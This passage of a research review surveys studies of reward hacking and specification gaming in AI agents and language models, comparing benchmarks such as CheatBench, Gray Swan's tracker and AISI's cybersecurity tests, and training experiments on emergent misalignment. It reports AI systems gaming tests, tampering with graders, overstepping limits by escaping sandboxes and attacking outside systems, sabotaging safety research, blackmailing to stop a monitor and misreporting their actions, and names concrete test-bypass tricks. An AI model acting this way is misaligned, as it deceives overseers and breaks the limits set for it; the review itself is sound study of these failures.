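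Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the models did badly only because nobody had told them the goal, by instructing Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned without the instruction. They conclude that stating the task does not by itself remove the failure. But Qwen3-235B-Instruct had an observed reward of about −20 before the instruction, so it had not been exploiting the score, and its remaining shortfall may just be poor navigation. It would have been better to test the instruction on GPT-5-mini, the model that looped.

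The RL runs are much better evidence of specification gaming. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using a method that compares several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces the better ones. Before training, the models scored near the floor on both measures. Afterwards they stepped back and forth on one arrow tile, and at the two larger sizes they collected about 22 points while making no progress. (The 14-billion-parameter run ended before it had fully converged.)

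Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration: the models find the loop at once and never try a lap. That may be true, but their own figures suggest another problem. The nearly perfect laps of Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of only 24, about two points more than the loop. As an illustration, suppose that entering an arrow tile earns 3 points, each move costs 1, and the track has eight tiles, four of them with arrows:

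one lap: 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in 8 moves

back and forth: 3 − 2 = 1 point in 2 moves

Both earn half a point per move, or 25 points in 50 moves, so a model that discovered laps would have no reason to prefer them, and more exploration would not help. Larger models and a bonus for varied output also did not stop the loop in the experiments.

Scores in the other games need to be checked against what the agent did. In one, a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present. The models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so the gap between GPT-5-mini's average observed score (28.1) and hidden score (13.4) does not show that it cheated only when unsupervised. Another game tests whether an agent avoids a tile that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the tile for something to collect.

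### Shortcuts in tasks that can be done honestly

An agent that can run programs and edit files has many more ways to game a task than one that steers a boat on a grid. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as searching logs and building a small predictive model. The jobs could be completed honestly, and the instructions did not mention cheating or evaluation. The benchmark recomputes the correct result where the agent cannot reach it and separately checks the record of the agent's actions for exploits, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative.

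Thaman, an independent researcher, sorts the exploits into six categories:

- taking answers from information that happens to lie near the task
- tampering with the code or settings that determine the score
- skipping required steps and faking their results
- satisfying a weak check on the form of the output
- tailoring the work to the visible tests
- disrupting the evaluation to avoid a bad score

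Several of these exploits have precedents in evolved software. GenProg's patches passed the visible tests by deleting the feature under test, and one of its candidates removed the files the scorer needed.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training on text as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, exploited only 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from example responses, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to RL. Thaman takes the gap as strong evidence that RL is associated with more reward hacking, but acknowledges that all of the later training differs. RL may have caused the gap, but so may DeepSeek-R1-Zero's lack of training on example responses.

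The number of exploits behind these percentages is small. Each model attempted 40 single tasks and 35 chains, five of each length from one task to seven. If every task in a chain counts separately, that makes

40 + 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 7) = 180 tasks

and the published rates would correspond to 1 exploit and 25. A difference of that size is very unlikely to be chance, but one more exploit by DeepSeek-V3 would have halved the ratio between them.

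In 72% of the runs with an exploit, the model's chain of thought included an explicit rationale, often describing the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving. Restricting what agents could access cut the exploit rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing their success at the tasks. Models that rarely exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses reward hacking only when an honest solution is within reach.

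The results above come from models that were simply given a task. In Terminal Wrench (2026), a collection of 331 exploitable tasks, models were instead asked to look for exploits. This is a good way to identify tasks with loopholes, but a model that finds one on request has followed its instructions, so the results don't measure how often it would exploit the loophole unasked.

### CheatBench and agents that keep failing

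*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when honest work is difficult. The benchmark has ten categories, nine of which put an agent in a working environment. Each task gives the agent reason to think it should do its own work, and defines an action that counts as cheating. Most tasks also contain a planted clue. In the writing task, for example, an interviewer will assess the agent's ability, and a log points to another candidate's submission. The agent cheats if it tries to read that submission, even if the attempt fails or the agent admits to it afterwards, but not if it only notices the clue.

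Several of the tasks cannot be passed honestly. The checker for a jigsaw puzzle rejects the true number of pieces, the drawing competition ranks every valid entry sixth, and the protein-design checker accepts only sequences that the researchers planted. Phan and colleagues made success look possible because an agent that sees an obviously broken task may reasonably try to repair it. The rates they report therefore describe agents that keep failing for reasons they cannot see, an unusual situation that probably encourages cheating.

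| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Board games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 100% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 55% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 40% | 93% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 55% | 100% |

The overall rate is the plain average of the ten categories, so it depends a good deal on which categories the researchers chose. Mathematical research accounts for more than half of Claude Opus 5.5's rate, which would fall from 11.2% to about 5.6% without it. Rankings also go out of date quickly. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported GPT-6 Astra's 48.2% as the lowest rate, before the results included Claude Opus 5.5.

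Dharna and colleagues could say that the older game-playing agents did not know what was expected of them. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected and went looking for a colleague's files. It wrote that it should not look, because passing off someone else's submission as its own would misrepresent its abilities, but its next command opened the file. The model had stated the expectation correctly just before violating it, though this is a single episode and the written chain of thought may not be what produced the action.

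Agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they wrote that they suspected a test of their honesty, compared with 62.3% of the others. This difference does not show that suspicion encourages cheating, because an agent usually has to find the planted loophole before it can suspect a test, and finding the loophole also makes cheating possible.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Phan and colleagues reran a chess test by Dean Valentine in which the agent could consult a chess program. According to the original prompt, the test measured the ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do by its own play. When they changed the wording to chess ability "with other players", the share of games in which the agent consulted the program fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to zero for Claude Fable 5.1. Each figure comes from 20 games.

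Adding "Don't cheat!" to the CheatBench prompts lowered the overall cheating rate from 47.4% to 2.8% for GPT-6 Astra and from 46.0% to 13.1% for Claude Fable 5.1, but only from 74.9% to 58.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A reminder to do its own work raised Gemini's rate slightly, from 74.9% to 79.6%. GPT-6 Astra mostly complied when told the rule and Gemini mostly did not, so the two models need different remedies, although both score badly on the unmodified test.

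The software that connects a model to its tools also affects how often it cheats. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with Meta's own software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. These averages exclude the category that tests whether a model tailors its estimates to please the user. The benchmark therefore rates a model together with its software.

It is unclear whether stronger models cheat more, as the larger networks did in the experiments by Pan and colleagues. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models and used a smaller share of those they found. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a study in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made tasks from common benchmarks impossible, and more capable models generally cheated more. Yet Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models in CheatBench, has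 the lowest cheating rate. Like those in *SpecBench*, these comparisons cannot separate the effect of a model's ability from that of its training.

### Why Gray Swan's rates are so much lower

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public ranking, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December 2026. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the tracker's reward hacking test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the test 0.8% of the time.

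Three models have an overall rate in both Gray Swan's test and CheatBench. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% with Gray Swan and 11.2% on CheatBench, Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and 77.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8% and 75%. A fourth, Claude Opus 5, scored 14.1% with Gray Swan and 48.8% across the nine CheatBench categories that put an agent in a working environment. All four models scored lower in Gray Swan's test, where Grok's rate was below Gemini's, while on CheatBench it was above. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% with Gray Swan and GPT-6 Astra scored 47% on CheatBench, but those are different versions, and OpenAI may have improved the model in between.

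The tests also count different behaviours. Faisal lists three kinds that Gray Swan treats as reward hacking: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using. CheatBench has no category for such damage, but it does count an agent that opens a forbidden file and gains nothing by it.

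Differences in wording could explain much of the rest of the gap. CheatBench deliberately leaves most of its expectations unstated, and a two-word reminder cut GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate to 2.8%, close to its successor's rate on Gray Swan's scenarios. If those scenarios state their rules more explicitly, we should expect a large gap. CheatBench's impossible tasks also widen it, since an agent that can succeed honestly has less to gain from a shortcut.

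The order at the top of Gray Swan's ranking is somewhat uncertain. If the 25 scenarios with five repeats amount to 125 attempts per model, a rate of 0.8% is a single attempt. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. That whole interval is still far below the rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the broad division between models with low and high rates holds.

Neither ranking comes from a company that develops the leading models, but their funding differs. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes the Center for AI Safety, which built CheatBench, as a nonprofit, and the center's *Research Projects* page invites donations. Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but Faisal adds that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest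 in the industry it ranks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan keeps editorial control of its conclusions and that it developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's model was still among the worst performers on reward hacking. Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and environment, so outsiders can at least look for signs of favouritism.

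### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These figures cannot reliably be combined into one estimate of how often language models cheat, because even audits of the same benchmark have reported very different rates. Cybench is a set of cybersecurity puzzles, each with a secret string that proves the agent has solved it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites a NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs and a second study that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful runs.

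The first percentage is a share of all logs and the second a share of successes, so an agent that cheats and still fails counts only in the first. The studies also define cheating differently. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), the longer version of the 2026 study, explains that it tested more models, counted failed attempts and probing of the test's infrastructure, and flagged any web search that named the particular puzzle. The earlier study counted 16 of 464 successful runs, in which agents had looked up published solutions or overwritten tests. The three percentages alone don't show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the counting.

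The rate in any such test is a product of several things:

rate = f × u × d

where f is the share of attempts in which the agent finds the loophole, u is the share of those in which it uses it, and d is the share of uses that the researchers detect. (This ignores false alarms.) With perfect detection, a rate of 20% could mean that an agent finds the loophole in one attempt out of five and always uses it. It could equally mean that the agent always finds it and declines four times out of five. The first agent would become much worse if it got better at searching, while the second has already shown some restraint.

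*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting reward hacking in programming tasks: tests hidden from the agent, a language model as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Hidden tests had exposed GenProg's bad patches, but they check only whether a program works, so an agent that copies a correct answer may pass them all.

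How researchers group repeated attempts can change a rate severalfold. In its software category, CheatBench counts a task as positive if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt. An agent that cheats independently in 20% of attempts would, with five attempts per task, get

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

under that rule, and 20% if every attempt counted separately.

Even if two tests agreed on all this, their pooled average would depend on how many attempts came from each. Suppose a model games 5% of the attempts in one test and 75% in another. With 900 attempts from the first and 100 from the second, the pooled rate is 12%. With the proportions reversed, it is 68% for the same model. Averages over real tests have the same problem, because no one has drawn the tasks at random from the work that people give to agents. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score on CheatBench shows only that an agent did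 not take the opportunities they had planted.

Comparisons within one test avoid most of these problems, because the tasks and counting rules stay fixed. Kouremetis gave 22 models the same 23 puzzles under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. In CheatBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash also cheated more when the prompt reminded it to do its own work.

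## Training experiments on how reward hacking spreads in language models

OpenAI's boat-racing agent could only steer a boat, so researchers couldn't test whether learning to circle the lagoon had changed how it behaved on other tasks. A language model uses the same network to write code, give advice and answer questions about itself, so training it on one of these tasks can change how it does the others. Researchers have tested for this by training models to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, then observing them on unrelated tasks.

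Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. It trained models on a series of tasks that they could game in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery. It then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. The models rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, although none of the earlier tasks had taught them to do so.

### Learning from examples of cheating

Models can pick up broad misbehaviour from examples alone. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it suggested that a bored user take random expired medicines. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. The model was not reward hacking, because it was copying examples and had no score to exploit.

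In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on about a thousand short conversations they had written to demonstrate reward hacking. In each one, a user sets a harmless task, such as writing a poem, and mentions how the answer will be scored, and the assistant games the score. After training, the model gamed scores in new settings. It also talked about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down, although neither behavior appeared in the training conversations. This setup is quite artificial because the model never discovered an exploit or was rewarded for using one.

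Developers could create similar training data by accident, because they often train one model on answers written by another. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested this with arithmetic puzzles in which a model could either find the answer or tamper with the test. They checked the arithmetic separately, so they knew exactly when a model had cheated. Models learned to cheat even when only 1% of the example answers contained cheating. The cheating resurfaced when the researchers later trained the models with RL, became more frequent, and spread to tasks beyond the original puzzles.

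### From coding exploits to sabotage

Anthropic's best-known experiment on this question trained a model with RL on real coding tasks rather than on examples of cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had only learned to predict text. RL can reinforce an exploit only if the model tries it, so they made sure the model knew some exploits. In one version, they trained it on invented documents, such as articles and blog posts, that described the exploits. In another, they put hints in the prompt. They then trained the model with RL on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs, chosen because they were vulnerable to reward hacking.

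The model had three ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. It could return an object that counted as equal to anything the test compared it with. It could end the program with the exit code for success before any test ran, much as GenProg's broken libtiff patches had passed by returning 0. Or it could add a configuration file that made the testing software report every test as passed.

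MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave the model six tests of misconduct outside these environments, and its results worsened on all six at about the time it learned to hack. When they asked it to help write code for the safety study, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. The tool it produced for detecting reward hacking was 65% as effective as one from a model that had not learned to hack. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear aligned in about half of its answers. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a case in which the model wrote in its private reasoning that its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to help people.

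According to The Decoder, the model behaved well in ordinary chats after training with human feedback but remained misaligned in programming tasks. A developer who checks a model mainly through conversation could therefore miss this misalignment. Charles Ofria's digital organisms evaded his test in a similar way, because selection acted only on how they behaved with the test inputs.

### Permission to cheat

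MacDiarmid and colleagues found a more effective remedy, *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt tells the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable. Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment* reports that this reduced the model's broader misalignment by roughly 75–90%, even though it continued to hack more than 99% of the time. Prompts that strictly forbade hacking produced the most misalignment.

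The proposed explanation is that the model learns what kind of assistant would behave this way. A simple calculation with invented numbers gives the idea. Treat each instance of cheating as evidence about whether the assistant is malicious or well-meaning:

odds after = odds before × P(cheats, if malicious) / P(cheats, if well-meaning)

Suppose a malicious assistant cheats 90% of the time. If the prompt doesn't mention cheating, a well-meaning assistant might cheat 10% of the time, so one instance of cheating multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 9. If the prompt allows cheating, a well-meaning assistant also cheats 90% of the time, and the odds do not change. If the prompt forbids it, a well-meaning assistant might cheat only 1% of the time, and the odds rise 90-fold. This calculation puts the three kinds of prompt in the order that the experiment found, although training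 does not literally perform it.

IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that permission to hack almost completely eradicated blatant misalignment. That overstates the effect if a tenth to a quarter of the misalignment remained. Permission also does not reduce the hacking itself, so a developer who wants working code still has to repair the tests. Anthropic uses the technique in training Claude as a backstop in case some hacks go undetected.

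### Attempts to repeat the result

Outsiders could not rerun Anthropic's experiment because the model and the coding environments were private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with public models and programming problems. When the prompt described the exploits and included a request not to use them, all four models still learned to use them in most settings. When information about the exploits came only from invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

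The spread to other misconduct was much less consistent. These are the results for the models that learned from documents, with two training runs each:

| Model | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

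In the colleague test, the model assists traders at a firm that will expand its AI program if one more human manager breaks the rules, and the model can fabricate a violation. In the monitor test, it can use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that detects misalignment. The highest average comes mostly from the colleague test, which contributes 65/6 = 10.8 of the 12.8 points. Some of that may not come from hacking, because the same model also drifted slightly towards misalignment when Golechha and colleagues trained it with the exploits disabled.

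They also used a stricter judge than Anthropic's, which counted a response as misaligned only if the model clearly showed ill intent. The original judges had sometimes counted gibberish or confusion from small models as misaligned. Because the judges differed, their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

Giving the model permission to cheat had no clear benefit in this replication, and the permissive prompts led to the most misconduct on the colleague and monitor tests. But Golechha and colleagues tried each prompt in only one run, on Olmo 7B. After learning of the exploits from hints, that model averaged only about 4% misconduct on the six tests without permission, so there was little for permission to prevent.

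Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got much closer to Anthropic's result with the public model Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could usually pass only by cheating, and they described two exploits in the prompt. Runs that learned to hack became more misaligned, while those that never did stayed about the same. When hacking was permitted, the runs that learned to hack scored much like models that had never learned to. Each of these conditions had five training runs, so this is stronger evidence about permission than the single runs on Olmo 7B. However, the setup is more artificial than Anthropic's because real coding tasks usually have an honest solution.

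A model may also fail to learn hacking in the first place. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that RL on its coding tasks did not elicit hacking from Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Researchers are less likely to publish such failures, so published experiments probably make the whole sequence look easier to produce than it is.

### Where permission stops working

A prompt helps only while the developer controls it, so Jose and Stastny tried to teach Llama the permissive view before RL. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a way for developers to find weaknesses. One of the documents opens with OpenAI's circling boat. The training seemed to work, since the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates, and judged its own exploits more favourably.

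After RL, however, the model was more misaligned than one that had never been given the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents. If the documents had no effect, the four runs with them would all score highest by chance only 1 time in 126. Part of the gap existed before RL, because the documents had already made the model more likely to disrupt the monitor, but the ordering stayed the same when Jose and Stastny left that test out.

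Similar documents did work when they created a new association. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on texts claiming that reward hackers judge ethical questions by consequences, and the model gave more consequence-based answers after it learned to hack. Learning to hack did not have this effect on a model that hadn't been trained on those texts. They suggest that invented documents can add a link between two traits more easily than they can remove the link between cheating and malice that a model learns from ordinary text. They tested this on one model and one set of tasks, and acknowledge that developers' own training on how a model should behave is probably much larger and might work better.

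Training a model under a prompt that permits bad behavior can also leave misconduct that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, under a prompt that told it to lie. When trained on its own lies, the model later behaved well on unrelated questions under similar or opposite prompts, but 11.6% of its answers were misaligned under the original prompt. When trained on another model's lies, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time under the original prompt.

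Other common remedies had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25% when they asked it to format the answers as Python code. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for Python-formatted answers was still 22.3%. Training a model on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code worked better, reducing that rate to 0.41%.

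These experiments trained models to copy examples, mostly of insecure code or lies, so they do not directly measure what happens after RL on exploitable tests. Dubiński and colleagues point out that in Anthropic's training, the model probably learns from its own answers and reasons before giving them. Both differences reduced the problem in their own experiments, but neither removed it completely. MacDiarmid and colleagues had already found that misconduct persisted in programming tasks after training on chats, so passing a test that looks nothing like the original training tasks is weak evidence that a repair worked.

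### A model trained on 80 faulty environments

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Qi, Wright and colleagues. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 production environments that they knew it could exploit. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. In one simulation, the model was told that the internet was real and that no outside targets were allowed, but it attacked an outside system that it had already described as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function.

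Before training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in these tests, so it is reasonable to attribute the later attacks to the training. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that Anthropic's released models did not show comparable behaviour either.

The misconduct spread differently than in the 2025 experiment. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when it had no obvious grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. According to Astral Codex Ten, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. The model had apparently learned to pursue a high score by almost any means but otherwise kept its earlier behaviour. The two experiments used different models and environments, so they do not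 show why only one produced sabotage.

A model that seeks the score for its own sake is hard to recognise when doing the task also earns a high score. Similarly, nobody could tell during training that the CoinRun agent was not looking for the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) opens with the CoinRun agent and tries to measure reward-seeking in language models by giving them contrasting beliefs. Qi, Wright and colleagues warn that ordinary alignment tests barely revealed what was wrong with Hacker-Opus.

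The experiment used realistic environments, but an unrealistically high share of them were exploitable. ITmedia reports that when Anthropic reviewed its production environments in April 2026, just over 10% had a problem of any kind, including broken tasks and wrong settings, whereas Hacker-Opus trained on environments that Anthropic had selected for being exploitable. Khalifa and Khan's experiment, which used 1% bad examples, suggests that a much smaller share can teach a model to hack, but not that it would lead to attacks on outside systems.

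Reading a model's reasoning can catch such behaviour, but penalising a model for stating an intention to cheat can lead it to stop stating the intention and continue cheating. Golechha and colleagues found that even without such a penalty, some of their models worked through a problem honestly in the chain of thought and then submitted an exploit. They saw this more often when training penalised the model for drifting from its earlier version, but they compared only a few runs.

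### Reward models pushed too far

Most of these models learned to exploit programs that check code. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a language model exploits the errors of a reward model instead. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. Let d be the square root of D, the measure of how far the language model has drifted from its starting point. The true score, meaning the large model's, closely followed

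d(a − b·d) when they generated n answers and kept the best-rated one

d(a − b·log d) when they trained with RL

where a and b depend on the reward model. For example, with invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the first formula rises to a peak of 1 at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. Choosing the best of n answers gives a drift of

D = log n − (n − 1)/n

so the peak comes at about 150 answers and the return to zero at about 24 million. Choosing among a few dozen answers would be safe with this reward model, and the danger would come from much stronger optimisation.

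Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. Penalising drift during RL did not improve the true score for a given amount of drift, so it worked much like stopping early. The experiment compares one model's judgement with another's, so it cannot detect errors that the large model shares with the small ones. The 2025 theorem on selecting the best of many answers has since strengthened the case for the single peak in the first formula.

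### Answers that convince people

People, like reward models, can approve behaviour that only looks right, as they did with the simulated hand that seemed to grasp an object. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the same happens with written answers. They used standard human-feedback methods to train language models to answer questions about long texts and solve programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct.

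The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. Without being asked to, the models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tried but were harder to read and check. Convincing wrong answers earned the same approval as correct ones and were apparently easier to learn.

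The time limit matters because a programmer with several hours would find many of these faults. But people who rate answers for a living also work quickly, so the limit is fairly realistic. Writing for a judge's approval can also be more dangerous than this. Qi, Wright and colleagues later reported that Hacker-Opus gave advice on building biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader.

OpenAI encountered a milder version of the problem in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 it updated ChatGPT's underlying model, GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas and angry impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. It thought these changes together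 had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The trial could not have shown whether the update was sycophantic, because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on tests designed to provoke them.

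Later research suggests that the conflict between approval and good advice extends beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including ones that involved deceiving or harming someone. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Collecting more ratings from these participants would only have strengthened the reward for flattery.

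## Unplanned reward hacking seen in frontier models

The Hacker-Opus and CheatBench studies were designed to investigate cheating, but evaluators have also found reward hacking while trying to measure something else. These cases are evidence that language models also cheat in tests that weren't designed to elicit it.

### Forbidden shortcuts in cybersecurity tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well language models can hack by hiding a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, in a simulated computer system. The model has to find the flag by exploiting weaknesses in the system, and each task limits what it may attack and how. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside those limits, or doing something the rules forbid, to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI did not prompt the models to cheat, and its use of the word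 does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

A separate language model read the full record of each run and marked any cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had identified by hand. The monitor may still have missed some attempts, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the results for 475 runs per model:

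| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

A rate of 12% over 475 runs has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so chance could explain the differences among OpenAI's three models. The gap between the companies' averages, 12.7% for OpenAI's models and 8.4% for Anthropic's, is harder to explain by chance.

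The models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. The most persistent attempt came in an unsolvable task that AISI had misconfigured. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

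AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They did not consistently admit to it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Models often acknowledged the action but called it permitted, which was not necessarily a lie, because AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules.

The models' chains of thought did not reliably reveal cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much it reasons from one action to the next, wrote no reasoning in 87% of cases. In other runs, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

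AISI also manually reviews the records behind its published capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating in those results has gone undetected, but any cheating the reviewers missed would not be counted.

### Why stronger models did not cheat more often

AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. Researchers had expected stronger optimisers to exploit their specifications more, and Pan and colleagues had found this for five of their nine faulty rewards. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

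Pan and colleagues varied only the ability of agents trained on the faulty reward, whereas AISI compared finished models that had gone through different training, including training meant to discourage misconduct. AISI concludes that this training substantially affects how much a model cheats. Both Anthropic models cheated at lower rates, which fits that conclusion, but five models from two companies are too few to test it.

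A stronger model also has less need to cheat, because it can solve more tasks honestly. Suppose that a weak model gets stuck on 60% of tasks and cheats on a sixth of those, while a strong model gets stuck on 20% and cheats on half:

weak model: 0.6 × 1/6 = 10%

strong model: 0.2 × 1/2 = 10%

Their cheating rates are equal, although the strong model is three times as likely to cheat when it gets stuck.

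Pan and colleagues also measured how far the true reward fell, whereas AISI counted runs with at least one attempt to cheat. A run in which the model searched the web for the answer therefore counts the same as one in which it attacked the evaluator's own systems. AISI warns that even if more capable models cheat no more often, they could do more damage and be harder to catch, which its rates would not show.

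### One model with three time horizons

Cheating can also make it impossible to measure how capable a model is. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. The estimate comes from over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

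When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

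| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

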